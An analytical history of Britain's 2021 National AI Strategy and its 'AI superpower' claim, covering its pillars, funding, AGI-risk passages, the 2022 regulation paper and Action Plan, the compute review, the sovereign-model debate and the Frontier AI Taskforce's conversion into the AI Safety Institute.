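# The UK National AI Strategy of 2021 and the ambition to make Britain an "AI superpower"

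## Origins and contents of the strategy, 2017 to September 2021

Boris Johnson's Conservative government published the UK's *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence, on 22 September 2021. Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, presented it to Parliament as a command paper, a statement of policy that needs no vote and has no legal force. She shared the foreword with Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, because AI policy belonged to both her Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and his Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). The Office for AI, a unit that worked for both departments, wrote the text. Ministers called it a plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower" and wanted it to guide policy across government.

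Officials defined AI loosely as "machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially machines that learn those tasks from data. This definition covers spam filters, navigation apps and AlphaFold, the system that the London company DeepMind had used to predict the shapes of proteins in 2020. ChatGPT was still fourteen months from release, and ministers mostly had specialised systems like these in mind.

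### From the 2017 review to the AI Roadmap

Most of the strategy was familiar from earlier British AI policy, which The Political Quarterly traces back to the Industrial Strategy of Theresa May's government. In January 2017 her ministers identified AI as a promising sector, and in March they announced an independent review of how to grow it, which was published that October (UK government, 2017). Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the company BenevolentTech, led the review. They focused on industry, proposing to train more specialists, strengthen the institutions that support AI, and make it easier for organisations to share data. To help with data sharing, they proposed "data trusts", arrangements in which the parties agree beforehand what each may do with the shared data.

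The government responded with the *AI Sector Deal* of April 2018, an agreement with companies and universities worth up to £0.95 billion. Up to £342 million of this came from existing budgets. The remaining £603 million counted as newly allocated, but it included contributions from industry and universities. In its announcement, the UK government (2018) put the newly allocated public money at more than £300 million and the private investment at almost £300 million. About a third of the total was therefore new public money.

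The deal mattered at least as much for the bodies that ministers set up under it. The AI Council was a committee of experts from business, universities and the public sector, meant to advise the government and speak for the field. The Office for AI was the civil service unit responsible for carrying out the deal and supporting the Council. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised on the trustworthy use of data and AI. Ministers also told the Office for AI to work with the Council to "create and deliver the AI strategy", so by the spring of 2018 they already expected to have a strategy, though they took nearly three and a half more years to publish one. The deal's timetable had the Council meeting by the middle of 2018, but the government did not establish it until 2019.

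The deal mainly produced training and research capacity. The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) lists 16 doctoral training centres with places for 1,000 PhD students over five years, £46 million of fellowships for leading researchers, and up to 2,500 places on conversion courses in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects. It also names Tabitha Goldstaub as chair of the AI Council, Hall as the council's skills champion, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as adviser to the Office for AI.

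In January 2021 the UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap* called for a national AI strategy. It made 16 recommendations, drawn from the Council's members and more than a hundred other experts, on research, skills, data and public trust, and the adoption of AI across the economy. The Council acknowledged that the government could not do all of this at once, and argued that it needed a national strategy to set priorities and a timetable. The Council also urged Britain to "double down" on its recent investment, pointing to Germany, which had committed €3.1 billion up to 2025, and France, which had committed €1.5 billion up to 2022. It did not think Britain could compete equally in every part of the economy, and advised choosing where to lead.

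A House of Lords committee had also been pressing for a strategy. It wanted a Cabinet committee to take charge of AI policy and, as its first task, commission one covering five years. The UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 22 February, was non-committal. Ministers were still considering the Roadmap, and they defended the division of AI policy between departments. By 9 September the strategy was nearly finished. According to the UK AI Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021), officials that day presented council members with a ten-year vision and three pillars, and the strategy published two weeks later kept both.

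### The science superpower and the exit from the EU

The Johnson government added to this inheritance by presenting AI as one means of making Britain a "science superpower", as the prime minister wanted. Its 2021 Innovation Strategy had named AI among seven families of technology in which the country needed a leading edge, and the Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy had called for British excellence in AI for both security and prosperity. Ministers kept May's target of raising public and private research spending to 2.4% of GDP by 2027.

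Brexit also shaped the strategy. Ministers wrote that Britain, having left the European Union, could build on its own regulatory regime with a "pro-innovation approach". In September 2021 DCMS also opened a consultation on changing the data protection law that Britain had carried over from the EU, including its rules on automated decisions about individuals. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed an AI Act covering all sectors. British ministers listed it, without criticism, among the foreign frameworks they hoped to shape. They also intended to stay in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

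### Assumptions, goals and pillars

Officials built the plan on three assumptions about the coming decade. Progress in AI would depend on access to people, data, finance and compute (processing power, memory and storage), and countries would compete hard for all of these. AI would become common in much of the economy, though some sectors and regions would miss out unless the government acted. Regulation would have to keep up with rapid changes in the technology.

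Each assumption has a corresponding goal and policy pillar. Ministers wanted more AI discoveries to be made and commercialised in Britain, the country to gain "the highest amount of economic and productivity growth due to AI", and its system of AI governance to be the most trusted and pro-innovation in the world. None of the goals has a numerical target. The growth goal does not specify a comparison either, so "highest" could mean higher than in other countries or simply as high as possible.

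The investment pillar has twelve numbered actions. The largest was a National AI Research and Innovation Programme, under which UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, would coordinate AI funding across its separate councils and link researchers with business. Ministers placed it in the slowest of their three timetables, "next 12 months and beyond". They meant to open new visa routes within six months. One would let graduates of top foreign universities come without a job offer, and another would give fast-growing companies a quicker way to hire abroad if they had at least ten employees at the start of a three-year period and had grown by more than 20% a year over it. In the same six months, officials planned to study which AI skills ordinary employees needed. There was good reason to act on skills, since Britain had more than 110,000 vacancies in AI and data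 science in 2020 and employers described 69% of such vacancies as hard to fill. But seven of the twelve actions commit the government to publish, consult on, consider or review something, including a study of the country's compute needs.

Officials began the adoption pillar by admitting that Britain had been better at inventing technologies than at selling them. A survey by the consultancy EY found that 27% of British organisations used AI in their business processes, 38% were planning or piloting it, and 33% had no plans to use it. The Office for AI and UKRI would therefore run a joint programme for sectors that had high potential but used little AI, again on the slowest timetable. The UK government's press notice, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, gave energy and farming as examples and tied the scheme to "levelling up", Johnson's policy of raising prosperity outside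 London and the South East. Other promises had firmer dates. The Ministry of Defence was to publish an AI strategy within three months, the Intellectual Property Office was to open a consultation on copyright and patents before the end of the year, and the health service was to have its own AI strategy in early 2022.

The Council's Roadmap had grouped governance with data and infrastructure, but the strategy made it a separate pillar. The main commitment under this pillar was to publish a White Paper, a formal statement of proposed policy, in early 2022 setting out the national position on regulating AI. Two supporting schemes were meant to reduce the need for binding rules. Within six months, the government would pilot an AI Standards Hub to organise British influence over technical standards, the voluntary specifications that industry bodies agree internationally. Within three months, the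 CDEI would publish a roadmap for "assurance", the audits, certificates and impact assessments that let outsiders check whether an AI system does what its maker claims, much as accountants check a company's books. Officials saw assurance as a business opportunity for a country with many lawyers and accountants.

### Why AI stayed with the sector regulators

Britain had no general AI law in 2021. Regulators dealt with AI within their existing remits. For example, the Information Commissioner covered AI that used personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority covered its use by banks, and the medicines regulator covered AI in medical devices. This policy dated back to the UK government's *AI in the UK* (2018), a reply to a Lords inquiry. In it, ministers agreed that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage. The Lords had recently repeated the view that sector regulators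 were better placed to oversee AI than any cross-cutting regime.

The UK government gave four reasons for the policy:

- The harms that people attribute to AI are often familiar harms in a new form, and what counts as the AI part of a system keeps changing, so it is hard to say where an AI law would begin and end.
- Uses of AI differ so much that a general law could cover only a little, and somebody would still have to work out the detail use by use.
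- Regulators had already started to respond in their own fields, and supporting them would be faster than agreeing on one regime for every sector.
- AI arrives together with other changes, such as mobile working and the dominance of large platforms. A regulator who looks at a risky use can deal with all of its causes at once.

These are reasonable arguments about AI as it was in 2021, but they all depend on the assumption that harm will arise in a particular use within an existing regulator's remit. That assumption applies poorly to a general-purpose system, whose maker cannot know what customers will do with it. It does not apply at all to the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Ministers said in the same pillar that they took this risk seriously.

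Officials acknowledged other weaknesses. Regulators might make contradictory demands on a company that sells to several sectors. Their remits overlapped, so it was unclear who was responsible, and some problems could go unaddressed. Regulation might narrow to the most prominent existing general law, particularly data protection, although the risks of AI are much wider. International bodies were also moving quickly and might overtake any national approach.

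The government therefore left the question open for the White Paper and named three main options. It could remove existing rules that held innovation back without good cause. It could keep the sector-based approach and ensure that regulators could use their powers flexibly. Or it could add cross-sector principles or rules specific to AI to make the regulators more consistent. Only the third option directly addresses the weaknesses that officials had just listed, most of which are failures of coordination. The main options did not include a single AI regulator or a comprehensive statute on the European model, although ministers reserved the right to consider others.

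### Money, delivery and measurement

The strategy came with no new money. Ministers prominently cited a figure of more than £2.3 billion in the text and the press notice, but this was the total that governments had put into AI since 2014. The items listed with specific amounts add up to about £1.2 billion. They include £250 million for an AI laboratory in the health service, £250 million for self-driving and connected vehicles, £372 million that the state-owned British Business Bank had channelled into AI companies, and £172 million for a computing centre in north-west England. Some of this funding, such as the money for doctoral centres and vehicles, was already in the Sector Deal.

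A commentary from the University of Birmingham, *The National AI Strategy* (2021), reached the same conclusion that autumn. It welcomed the survival of most of the earlier recommendations but found no new investment, and called the strategy "ambitious intentions, awaiting investment". This was largely a matter of timing, because the Treasury was due to settle departmental budgets in a Spending Review in October. AI Council members had discussed how the strategy and the review would interact before the strategy was published. The CBI (2021), the employers' federation, welcomed the strategy and called the Spending Review a chance "to match rhetoric with action". Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, did announce some money in October: 2,000 AI scholarships for disadvantaged students, twice as many of the top research fellowships, and, as ITPro's *Building an AI superpower* reported, £550 million for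 skills. David Shrier of Imperial College London told the magazine that Britain needed roughly three times the investment under discussion. Still, ministers could have waited a month to publish. Instead they released a ten-year plan without a budget, and the Council's request to "double down" went unanswered in the strategy it had asked for.

The Office for AI was responsible for delivery. The AI Council was to help and to hold the government to account for the strategy's actions. This was an odd role for a committee that had called for the strategy, gathered evidence for it and seen it before publication. The Council also had little to hold the government to yet, because ministers had only promised a detailed and measurable plan for the first stage "later this year". In slides on delivering the strategy, the government said that this Action Plan would follow the Spending Review and would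 set the level of investment and the method of monitoring.

Ministers also promised to publish quantitative indicators, separately and at regular intervals, "to hold ourselves to account". They did not say what the indicators would measure or when the first would appear. The nearest thing to a test of success in September 2021 was a one-page diagram of hoped-for results, such as "Greater UK AI exports" and "Improved public trust in AI", none of which had a figure or date.

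## The superpower claim, the AGI passages and the first year of delivery

Ministers never defined "AI superpower", and they used the phrase both for a status Britain hoped to reach and for one it already held. The government headed its foreword "Our ten-year plan to make Britain a global AI superpower", and on the closing pages hoped that the three pillars would set the country "on its way" to being one. In between, officials wrote that "the UK is an AI superpower" and had to "maintain" its position among the others. It is therefore unclear whether the ten years were for reaching the status or for keeping it. In their vision of the coming decade, officials also wrote of "existing superpowers like the US and China", whose dominance they expected technological change to weaken. There they treated Britain as one of the countries that stood to gain from this change, rather than as a superpower.

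The ambiguity matters because becoming a superpower means closing a gap and finding the money to do it, while a country that is already one needs only to keep its position. Ministers had no new money in September 2021, so it suited them to describe Britain as already a superpower, and by the following summer they had settled on that description. The UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) described the strategy as a plan for Britain "to remain a global AI superpower", although the original title had used "make".

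### What third place measured

The UK government supported the claim mainly with international comparisons, some of them without a source.

| Measure | Britain's position | Source in the footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2020 | Third, behind the US and China | None |
| Number of AI companies | Third, behind the US and China | None |
| Citations of AI publications per head | Third | Stanford University's AI Index, 2021 |
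| Likely destination for AI researchers who move abroad | Second, behind the US | Perry World House, 2021 |
| Funding for firms creating or adopting AI, 2020 | £1.78 billion (France £525 million, Germany £386 million) | Unpublished survey figures from Tech Nation |

These are real strengths. According to the figures in the last row, British firms raised nearly twice as much as French and German firms together. Stanford's data for 2021, which the UK government cited a year later, again put Britain third in the world and first in Europe, with $4.65 billion of private investment and 49 newly funded AI companies. The European ranking probably matters most to someone choosing a European base for an AI business.

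The rankings are much weaker evidence that Britain belonged with the US and China, because a country can rank third with half the leader's total or with a twentieth of it. The UK government gave amounts for France and Germany, which ranked below Britain, but not for the two countries ahead of it. In the same discussion of finance, officials conceded that British deals in "deep tech" (companies built on scientific or engineering advances) were still considerably smaller than American ones.

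Some of the measures also make a medium-sized country look stronger than it is. Citations per head are a fair guide to how productive a research system is for its size, but training a large model costs no less in a country with fewer people. On total AI publications in 2021, the UK government ranked Britain fourth, behind China, the US and India. A count of companies gives a five-person start-up the same weight as DeepMind, the strategy's main scientific example. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, which neither the count nor the investment total would show. Ministers knew that ownership was a problem. They repeated the AI Council's warning that a gap in venture capital for expansion, from "series B" rounds onwards, made it hard for AI companies to grow and stay British.

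The comparison with France and Germany also deserves some caution. It covers firms "adopting or creating" AI, which could include many businesses that merely use it. The figures came from the chief executive of Tech Nation, a mostly government-funded programme that promoted the technology sector, and were unpublished, so outsiders could not check them. Given Stanford's data, the direction of the comparison is probably right, but the ratio may be wrong.

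The strategy's own list of what progress in AI depends on is a better test than any of these rankings. Britain attracted researchers, but 81% of respondents to a survey by the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping top talent. Finance was plentiful early in a company's life but scarcer later. The UK government also cited its own recent report suggesting that British computing infrastructure lagged behind that of the US, China, Japan and Germany. So Germany, which had about a fifth of Britain's AI funding on Tech Nation's figures, was ahead on an input that the strategy treated as essential.

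### The label as a signal

Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and opportunity*, read the strategy primarily as a "signalling" document. This reading gives the "superpower" label its best defence, because investors and researchers can settle in many countries and tend to go where they expect others to go, so a confident claim can help make itself true. In the foreword, ministers openly stated that they wanted to "signal to the world" that they would build the most pro-innovation regulatory environment anywhere.

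Foreign governments were also an audience. The Global Government Forum's *UK makes bid to become global AI superpower* reported that the DCMS minister Chris Philp spoke at the launch of playing "a leading role in shaping the way the world governs" AI. Britain had just given up its vote on EU law, including the proposed AI Act, and a place directly behind the US and China gave allies a reason to listen. Even the strategy's lack of novelty helped. The University of Birmingham called it "reassuringly familiar", and investors generally like policy that survives a change of prime minister.

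A signal persuades people mainly when the sender has to give something up to send it. The superpower claim came without a budget, at a time when France and Germany had put sums and dates on their commitments. An American venture fund could find out how much Britain had raised without reading a command paper. The government also left "superpower" undefined and said Britain already was one, so it could not fail to become one.

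The "superpower" label probably did little harm abroad. It may have done more at home, where it made the weaknesses in compute and late-stage finance look like minor problems rather than reasons to doubt the claim. It is hard to prove that the label changed any decision, but the government's specific response to both weaknesses in 2021 was to study them further.

### The two passages on AGI

A few paragraphs in the strategy, which is more than sixty pages long, deal with AGI. The first passage comes early, under the heading "The longer term", and opens by warning against prediction. The government wrote that since the 1950s cycles of hype had given way to "AI winters", when interest and money dried up, while the promised results stayed "about 20 years away". It added that AGI might seem like science fiction, but that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the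 field". The government's "first focus" was on systems that already existed, but it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch the technology, to take the possibility of AGI seriously and to steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

The footnotes offer narrow support for the claim about the fringes. They cite a 2016 article in *Technology Review*, the book *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a paper on AI ethics from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Russell also co-wrote the article, so the claim rests largely on one man, though he is a co-author of the field's standard textbook. The officials do not seem to have fully absorbed his argument. They ended their discussion of AGI's impact by remarking that AI could change the world long before any system "wakes up", but Russell's worry is that a capable system pursuing a badly specified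 goal could be dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

The second passage, in the governance pillar, is blunter. In it, the UK government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Officials did not explain "non-aligned", which describes an AI system whose goals or behaviour depart from what people intend. In the introduction they had taken seriously the possibility that AGI might arrive, and here they named one way it might go wrong. They also distinguished this danger from misuse, seeking to protect the country from both "bad actors using AI" and "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". For a government in 2021, this was a clear statement that AI might cause great harm without anybody intending it. Deepfakes, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure follow immediately, as risks for "here and now".

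Three commitments went with the passage:

- Within six months, the government would establish medium- and long-term "horizon scanning", meaning regular monitoring for new developments, to improve its awareness of AI safety.
- The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks. This would include evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure.
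- Over twelve months or more, the government would work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks.

The three commitments were loosely drafted. Horizon scanning, the only one with a firm deadline, is in the summary table at the front but not among the ten numbered actions at the end of the pillar. The assessment of long-term risk is in the numbered list but has no date. The work on catastrophic risks is in both places, but its aim in the list is to learn how to "anticipate and prevent" them, and in the table to learn which public sector actions can "safely advance AI and mitigate" them. Officials also cited their powers under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers intervene in takeovers, as a way to deal with a few worrying actors. They promised that central government and the security agencies would consider AI, narrow or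 more general, as "a top-level security issue".

Almost all of this commits the government to finding things out. That was a sensible place to start in 2021, because officials could hardly regulate a risk that few of them were equipped to judge. But ministers gave the work no budget or dedicated team, and did not say what findings would lead them to act. They also did not connect it to the three options for regulation in the same pillar, so even an alarming assessment had no obvious way to influence the rules.

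### Possible influences and first readers

The strategy does not credit anyone with the AGI wording, but *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), published that June, is a close precursor. Toby Ord is a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and several of his co-authors worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. The report set out how Britain should prepare for extreme risks, including engineered pandemics and a human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values". It recommended that the government build its own capacity to anticipate and monitor progress in AI, at an estimated £600,000 a year, and bring in more technical experts, at £1.5 million a year.

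Less than four months later, ministers promised horizon scanning, a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" and an evaluation of the government's technical expertise. These promises closely resemble proposals in *Future Proof*, and both documents cite the same GCHQ paper. But the strategy's footnotes do not mention *Future Proof*, and its ten governance actions leave out other proposals from Ord and colleagues, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command systems and stress-testing AI systems throughout their working lives. Ministers did not adopt the proposed costs either. It seems plausible that the report influenced the passage, but the evidence is circumstantial.

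Readers who worried about AI safety were pleasantly surprised. In online discussions among effective altruists, a movement that seeks to do the most good and takes a strong interest in catastrophic risks, one reader was glad that the government's agenda included AGI safety and catastrophic risk. Another was impressed by the quality of the advice officials had evidently received. Someone later credited *Future Proof* with the AGI section but gave no evidence for the link.

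### The regulation paper of July 2022

In place of the overdue White Paper on regulation, ministers published a policy paper with "emerging" proposals on 18 July 2022, eleven days after Johnson announced that he would resign. They moved the White Paper to the end of the year. Of the three options from 2021 they combined the second and a weak form of the third. Existing regulators would stay in charge, and the government would give them shared principles without legal force. As the UK government's *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation* summarised them, the six principles required developers and users to:

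- ensure that AI is used safely;
- ensure that it is technically secure and works as designed;
- make it appropriately transparent and explainable;
- consider fairness;
- identify a legal person who is responsible for it;
- clarify how people can seek redress or contest an outcome.

Each regulator would work out what a principle meant in its own field, and would consider guidance or voluntary measures first.

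The EU's draft law set a fixed definition of AI, but the UK government declined to do the same. Officials instead named two characteristics of AI that create problems for existing rules. "Adaptiveness" means a system learns from data, so people may be unable to explain its reasoning. "Autonomy" means it can act without continuous human control, so it may be unclear who is responsible for what it does. Regulators could then write more detailed definitions for their own sectors.

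Officials also asked regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Unaligned AGI was among the most hypothetical risks in government policy, but ministers had said ten months earlier that they took it seriously. The two positions are compatible, because a medicines or financial regulator is the wrong body to deal with AGI. But dealing with AGI risk then depended entirely on the separate work with the security agencies.

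The paper has a more immediate gap in its treatment of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a little over four months after the paper came out. Officials named OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA. In their worked example, a start-up builds a product on such a model and wants to sell legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The relevant regulators explain what each field requires, but the company that trained the model plays no part. In theory the principles could apply to anyone involved in the life of an AI system, but only where a regulator saw a risk to manage within its remit.

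Wendy Hall, then acting chair of the AI Council, welcomed "important early steps". GRC World Forums, a publisher on compliance and risk, noted that officials mostly treated enforcement as secondary to promoting innovation. The UK government acknowledged that regulators had unequal powers. For example, the Information Commissioner could fine organisations for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine them for breaking equality law. Officials saw no need for legislation yet, though they did not rule it out.

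### The Action Plan

The Action Plan came out on the same day, more than six months later than promised. It is mainly a list, by pillar, of what departments had done. The UK government counted these among its deliveries:

- the Defence AI Strategy;
- the roadmap for AI assurance;
- the pilot of the AI Standards Hub;
- a standard for public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms;
- the new visa routes;
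- the extra scholarships and fellowships from the autumn Budget;
- a response to the consultation on AI and intellectual property, with proposals to make it easier to analyse copyright material for machine learning.

This is a respectable record for ten months, and several items match dated promises in the strategy. But most of the items are publications, pilots or announcements, which is largely what the strategy had promised. Ministers also listed some funding, such as £117 million for doctoral training centres and £35 million to help businesses adopt AI. They padded the list with items such as the renewal of a procurement system, the tax authority's decision to begin writing an AI strategy, and the Rural Payments Agency's update of a crop map.

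Some larger commitments had slipped or were no longer mentioned. An evidence review led by the Turing Institute had replaced the promised study of compute needs, and it fed into a wider Future of Compute review that DCMS had only just launched. The UK government did not mention the National AI Research and Innovation Programme, which was the strategy's first action, or the AI strategy for the health service, which was due in early 2022. Delivery slides by Tom Rodden, then DCMS's chief scientific adviser, had promised the overall level of investment, but ministers left it out and only repeated their total for spending since 2014.

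The UK government also did not produce the quantitative indicators it had meant to use to hold itself to account. It was still "committed to developing appropriate metrics" and was collecting baseline data on the size of the AI sector. Such data would be useful, but a sector can grow for many reasons, so its size alone would not show whether the strategy was working.

The Action Plan contains nothing on long-term risk. It does not mention AGI, the assessment of long-term safety or the work on catastrophic risks, and it does not report on horizon scanning, whose six-month deadline had passed in March. The work may still have been done, since some of it would have involved security agencies that publish little. But the same pillar covers GCHQ's internal AI policy and the new Defence AI Centre, so secrecy does not fully explain the omissions. More likely, there was little to report or the subject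 was no longer a government priority. Britain had no public body dedicated to the risks of advanced AI until 2023, when a later government set up what became the AI Safety Institute.

Ministers said they would update the Action Plan every year, and left the missing metrics for those later editions. The UK government's web page for the plan gives a publication date of 18 July 2022 and lists no updates since.

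## Compute, a British language model and the safety summit, 2023 to mid-2024

Ministers had admitted in the strategy that Britain lagged behind the US, China, Japan and Germany in compute, but they had no full plan for catching up until March 2023. The government had also noted a growing gap between the compute available to large companies and to researchers, and called access to compute "both a competitiveness and a security issue". While officials studied what the country needed, Boris Johnson and then Liz Truss left office. Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, and in February 2023 he moved AI policy to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

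### The Future of Compute Review

Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, which he and four other experts published on 6 March 2023. They found that in November 2022 Britain had 1.3% of the world's compute capacity and no machine among the 25 fastest in the Top500, an international ranking of supercomputers. Public bodies bought machines piecemeal, nobody had a long-term plan, and public investment in compute for AI was "seriously lagging".

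*UK Exascale comes a big step closer*, from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, shows how far Britain was from exascale, which is a billion billion calculations a second. ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, can do 19.5 million billion calculations a second. Frontier, which in 2022 became the first American machine to pass the exascale mark, is more than 50 times faster. Japan and the EU had not reached exascale either, according to the minister's answer in the UK Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*.

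The 1.3% figure probably also comes from the Top500, which ranks only machines whose owners submit them. The list leaves out most commercial data centres, so it is a better guide to public supercomputers than to the compute a British company could rent. The Tony Blair Institute's later *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* gives Britain a larger but still small share of the world's computing power, about 3%, much of it poorly suited to AI.

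Two of the panel's ten recommendations were for new machines. The first was an AI Research Resource, which would open by the summer of 2023 and give researchers 3,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations). The second was an exascale computer, which the government would build in phases from 2023 to 2026 so that users had time to prepare. In that month's Budget the government pledged about £900 million for the two, and in November it added £500 million. Compute was the first weakness identified in the strategy to attract a large sum of public money. Even so, Microsoft alone planned to spend £2.5 billion on British data centres over three years, and Labour shelved the exascale machine in 2024.

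The panel had much less to say about how people might misuse all this computing power. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called this a missed opportunity. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that had helped to write *Future Proof*, and one of her four co-authors worked at OpenAI. They argued that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern, because the hardware is concentrated in few hands, easy to count and hard to copy, unlike data, algorithms and talent. They wanted the government to explore four measures:

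- Researchers who asked the AI Research Resource for large amounts of compute would have to show that they were using it responsibly, or accept outside review.
- Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, at first perhaps voluntarily, and might later need a licence.
- Firms that sell compute would check who their largest AI customers were, much as banks do.
- Academics would get access to the models that companies had already trained, as well as to chips.

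The government could have adopted the first measure easily, since it was paying for the machines. Reporting and customer checks would have achieved less on their own, because Britain has so little of the world's compute that it hosts few of the largest training runs. Whittlestone and colleagues hoped that Britain would set an example, so their case depends on larger countries following it.

### The dispute over "BritGPT"

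The plans for public machines raised the question of what to train on them. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022) urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in large language models. Otherwise, the Council warned, Britain risked "handing the keys" to a strategic technology to overseas companies. The Council wrote to the science minister that month, according to *AI Council*, a page by ML@CL, a machine learning group at Cambridge.

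In February 2023 Adrian Joseph, a Council member and BT's chief data and AI officer, told the Commons science committee that Britain should invest in a national language model or risk losing out to the large technology companies and possibly China. The press called the idea "BritGPT". The same month, Tony Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, argued that a domestic model could support public services and make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers.

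People who supported a national model had different things in mind. Some wanted a British rival to ChatGPT, and others a system for the government's own use. The AI Council, in *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), added a "proving ground", where researchers and practitioners could work on the problems of applying AI to national priorities. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) concentrated on a model for the public sector, and compared three ways to get one:

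- Buying a commercial model would be quick and cheap, but the government would have little control over safeguards, bias and privacy, and would depend on the supplier.
- Building one from scratch would give the most control, but it was expensive and risky, and the government was badly suited to the research.
- Commissioning a developer to build a model to official standards, then running it on secure government machines, was a middle course.

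The research group Epoch told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that building and maintaining the infrastructure for a large language model would cost $300–600 million, while renting enough compute to train one would cost perhaps $40–100 million. The government had just pledged £900 million for compute and could have found such sums. The harder problem was that a model dates quickly. Ian Hogarth, the investor whom Sunak had put in charge of a government taskforce on AI, told the committee's *Large language models* hearing on 12 September 2023 that GPT-4 had been the only model of its scale when OpenAI trained it, but that there would probably be ten by the middle of 2024.

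At the same hearing Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases its models openly, suggested that developers could save money by adapting open models that others had paid to train. Abu Dhabi's government had just funded one that rivalled GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and France had put €40 million into open-source development. Brooks said that if ministers were serious about making Britain an "AI superpower", they should invest across the whole field instead of only at the frontier. His company stood to gain from that advice, but he was right that most uses of AI do not need the largest model.

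In February 2024 the Lords recommended that the government explore a sovereign model, and thought commissioning one might work best. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had already said at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) hearing of 28 November that he saw the advantages of a sovereign model "in principle" but wanted to "wait for the evidence". He added that the spending on compute would allow Britain to acquire one later if it chose.

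Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford machine learning researcher who had recently joined the Lords, attacked the idea of a sovereign British language model in the autumn of 2024. He told the House that it would be "pointless, because of the prohibitive costs" to compete with American companies in training models like GPT-4, according to The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"*. He would rather back British companies that built medium-sized models and give them privileged access to public data.

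This is a strong objection to a British ChatGPT, and the Tony Blair Institute later agreed that Britain "cannot and should not" try to compete in training frontier models. The objection is weaker against the committee, which had rejected building a model from scratch and had not proposed to match GPT-4. Tarassenko did not oppose every national model either, so much of the dispute was about size. By June 2026 he was an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, and Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records him asking ministers to fund a sovereign model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

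### From sovereign models to safety research

Ministers acted on part of the Council's case while the argument continued. On 24 April 2023 Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* next-generation AI. They wanted it to build "sovereign" national capabilities, mainly so that public services could use foundation models. The taskforce would spend its £100 million on infrastructure and public procurement, and launch the first pilots within six months. It would report directly to Sunak and Donelan, who modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Safety was already part of the plan, and Donelan called it the greatest capability Britain could develop.

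The emphasis changed within eight weeks. On 18 June ministers appointed Hogarth as chair and gave him safety research as a key focus before a global summit that autumn. The UK Government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, does not use the word "sovereign". AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its work on the risks of the most advanced systems.

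Hogarth explained the new purpose to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee five days later. His core objective was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise inside government to judge AI systems independently. Private companies had driven most of the recent progress and were "marking their own homework" on safety. When he arrived, DSIT had one person with a background in machine learning research, an adviser to the secretary of state. Eleven weeks later he had ten experts, although industry would pay such people ten times as much. His advisory board included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ.

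Baroness Harding asked whether the Taskforce had given up on opportunities for Britain. Hogarth replied that this was a "sequencing challenge", with national security risks first and opportunities later. But the Taskforce never reached the second stage. On 1–2 November, little more than six months after it began as a body for building sovereign capability, ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which would test models built by others. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that ministers left the work on public sector AI and British capabilities with DSIT's policy teams.

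Hogarth connected the two aims in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He predicted that governments would come to see AI as decisive for their economies and armed forces, and would protect their own companies and block foreign takeovers. He regretted that Google had been able to buy DeepMind, and asked whether Britain should buy it back. He also thought the resulting race could bring AGI sooner and that nationalism was "a dangerous path". In the long run he wanted a non-profit global organisation to run AI as a public good. He saw a more ambitious national strategy as a step towards that, because Britain needed its own capability to get "a credible seat at the table".

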